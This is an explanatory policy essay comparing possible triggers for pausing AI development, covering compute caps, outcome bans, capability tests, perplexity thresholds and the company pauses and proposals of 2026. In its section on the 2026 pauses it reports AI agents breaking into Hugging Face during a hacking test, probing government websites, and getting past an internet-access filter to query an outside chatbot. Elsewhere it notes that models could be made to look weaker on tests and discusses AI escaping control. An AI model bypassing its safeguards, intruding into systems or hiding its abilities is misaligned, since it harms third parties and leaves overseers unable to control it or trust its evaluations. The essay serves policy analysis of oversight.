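In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement contains no compute figure, and the accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

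Stop the AI Race took up the demand in its marches of November 2026. According to La Nación, about 150 people marched in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar describing the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control".

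These definitions would ban different systems. An AI that outperformed everyone at every mental task but reliably obeyed its owners would be banned under the statement but might be legal under Casar's description. An AI that escaped from its developer and copied itself across the internet would fit Casar's description even if it were worse than most people at drafting a contract.

A ban on an outcome covers every way of reaching it. A developer who built a superintelligence with a new algorithm, heavy inference or a distilled model would break the law, as would one who used 10^28 FLOP. The ban also allows harmless models, so the weather services in the earlier example could train their forecasting model without an exception.

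A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so nobody can tell in advance which training run will break the ban. Each company could honestly say that its next model would fall short of superintelligence, and inspectors would have no grounds for stopping any particular run, even if one of the companies turned out to be wrong. Most criminal laws deter people by punishing them afterwards, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, as advocates of the ban fear, there might be no government left to punish anyone. Governments could also ban attempts to build one, but then they would have to prove intent, and the code for training a superintelligence might look much like the code for training a better chatbot.

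An outcome ban therefore needs an earlier trigger that inspectors can measure. Miotti's draft and MIRI's both pair the ban with a compute cap. The cap lets governments stop a training run before it produces a model, and the ban gives them legal grounds to act if a model trained below the cap turns out far more capable than expected.

### Triggers based on tested capabilities

Governments could forbid developers to continue once a model shows a particular ability, rather than naming a final outcome. AI companies already have voluntary rules of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for AI that can improve itself. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this level is too permissive, relies on indicators that nobody can measure and contains an escape hatch.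 The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months.

A numerical limit leaves less room for argument, but a limit of two months, or about 330 hours of work, would be expensive to measure. Evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks or months, and would have to pay people to do them to find out how long they take. METR's existing tasks are much shorter.

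Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a trigger closer to the danger: AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2023. Forethought thinks this would probably require AI that can do more than 75% of the tasks in AI research. However, a company's research pace is visible mainly to the company itself. Forethought points out that AI companies can currently rule out extremely rapid progress by a rival because they know roughly how many chips it has. If AI made software progress very fast, they could no longer rule it out from the chip count.

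Capability tests can detect gains that a FLOP count misses, including gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. They detect gains from inference only if the testers spend as much compute on each question as a determined user would. The results also come late, and developers who could lose their model have a reason to make it look weaker than it is.

Even friendly inspectors may struggle to see enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that are hard for companies to game. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully given outside evaluators the employee-level access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A treaty would require much more of them, since Chinese officials would need that kind of access to American laboratories and American officials to Chinese ones.

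### Rules for large developers

Governments could also start by choosing which companies a pause covers. Amodei's proposed legislation, discussed below, would apply to companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, and California's SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. A pause defined this way might bar any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous year from training a more capable general model.

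This approach covers work that a limit on individual runs misses. A company couldn't avoid it by splitting training into several smaller runs, or by training a large teacher model and selling only the student. It would also cover experiments, such as those that made GPT-5's smaller training run possible.

A rule about who must stop still has to define what they must stop doing, so the choice between compute and capability remains. It would also miss small developers. A run at MIRI's cap costs fairly little, so a start-up with a much better algorithm might train a dangerous model without coming near a billion-dollar threshold. Companies could move research into separate firms to stay under the threshold, though a law can treat firms under common ownership as one. State laboratories have no revenue and may publish no accounts, so the rule suits domestic law better than a treaty.

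### Limits on chips, clusters and research

Limits on chips restrict everything developers do with them, including training, experiments and inference. As *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes, the narrow supply chain for chips gives governments leverage, which they could use to freeze production or limit the size of clusters. But the same chips run permitted models, so a production freeze would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools. Companies would keep the chips they already own, and better algorithms would keep increasing what developers could do with them.

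A narrower version limits only the compute a company uses for research and development. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers such a limit to capability thresholds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that decisions about which models are too risky will inevitably be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. A research limit avoids many of those decisions, and companies could keep serving their customers.

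If a company owned a million H100s and could use only a tenth of them for research, it would have 100,000 research chips. At 35% of peak speed, these would do about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. The company would have fewer chips for experiments, but it could use all its research chips for one very large run unless governments also capped individual runs. Inspectors would have to check how it divided its chips between research and customers, which outsiders cannot do now. The two uses also overlap, because a company can train its next model on text that its current model writes for customers.

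Another weakness of limits on research spending is that compute keeps getting cheaper. A company with a fixed budget could buy about twice as much after two years and four times as much after four. A government could also help its own companies by giving them cheap electricity or chips.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, and FLOP thresholds don't seem to have played a part in these decisions.

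In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The size of that run evidently mattered, but OpenAI described it as the largest it had planned and cited no compute limit.

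On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause reached further than any cap on training compute would have, because it also covered tool use by finished models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools such as a web browser. The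 Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to what its systems had done.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay did not follow an incident. The company had decided, by its own safety standard, that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it judged in January that the improvements fell short.

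Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already told investors in its October stock-market listing documents that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes the delay is real because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

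Lifland estimates from his group's model of AI progress that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small partly because Anthropic's other research continued.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed new laws. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In Part 2, he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large and he thinks safe development is possible. He wants companies to assess risks before they train or use a new frontier model, and wants outsiders to test the models and work inside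 the companies as evaluators. He also proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule for pacing the frontier.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The table shows how each proposal defines its limit.

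| Proposal | What the limit is measured in | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Time, starting when a company has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it |
| Anthropic's voluntary trial | Time, starting when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days |
| Amodei's rule for pacing the frontier | Capability, with safety and security standards to match | None given |
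| OpenAI's limit on superintelligence | Capability compared with that of people | None given |
| OpenAI's thresholds on the way there | Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests | None given |

None of these limits is expressed in FLOP. Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies devote to making models more capable, but he preferred capability thresholds. Lifland disagrees with that choice.

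The speed limit would bar a company from using a new model to help make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. It would not stop anyone from training a stronger model. With a 60-day wait, a company that finished a model on 1 March would have to wait until 30 April, and its researchers would have to work with older models until then. The limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

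Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. If the rule applied only to "significantly" better models, a company might release a large improvement as several small ones. It could also present capability research as safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

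OpenAI's proposal is less definite. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

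Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss that developers track during pre-training, so a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has an advantage over most capability tests as a trigger, because developers can forecast loss from small experiments and could often tell before a large run whether it would cross a threshold. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity would also reflect improvements in pre-training methods and data. But it would probably miss much of what models gain from reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, which improve problem-solving more than prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have to use the same test text and adjust for differences in how they split it into tokens.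 The text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. As with FLOP counts, nobody knows what level of perplexity is dangerous.

### Comparing the triggers

The table rates each trigger on whether developers and regulators can tell before training whether a run is forbidden, whether a rival state can check compliance, how hard it is to get around, and how narrowly it targets dangerous AI. The ratings are rough judgements, and better inspection technology would improve several of them.

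| Trigger | Known before training | Checkable by a rival state | Hard to get around | Narrow in what it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, in declared data centres; poorly for small hidden clusters | Partly; better algorithms, inference and distillation weaken it | No; a low cap also stops harmless models |
| Superintelligence, banned by name | No | No | Yes on paper, since it covers every method | Yes |
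| Tested capabilities | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the model | Partly; a developer can hide abilities | Yes, if the tests measure the right danger |
| Perplexity | Mostly, if training methods stay the same | Only with access to the model and agreed test text | Partly; it misses much of reinforcement learning and inference | Partly; good text prediction is not dangerous in itself |
| Size of the developer | Yes | Poorly for private companies and state laboratories | No; small developers escape it | No |
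| Chips and clusters | Yes | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones | Partly; developers can do more with the chips they have | No; permitted uses suffer too |
| Research compute | Yes | Poorly; outsiders cannot see how a company divides its chips | Partly; research and customer use overlap | Partly; customers keep their service |
| Waiting period after training | No; it starts once the model exists | Only with access like an employee's | Partly; developers can relabel research or split improvements | Yes; it stops one use of a new model |
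| A serious incident | No | Only if the company discloses it | No; a company can conceal it | Yes, if the pause covers only the systems involved |
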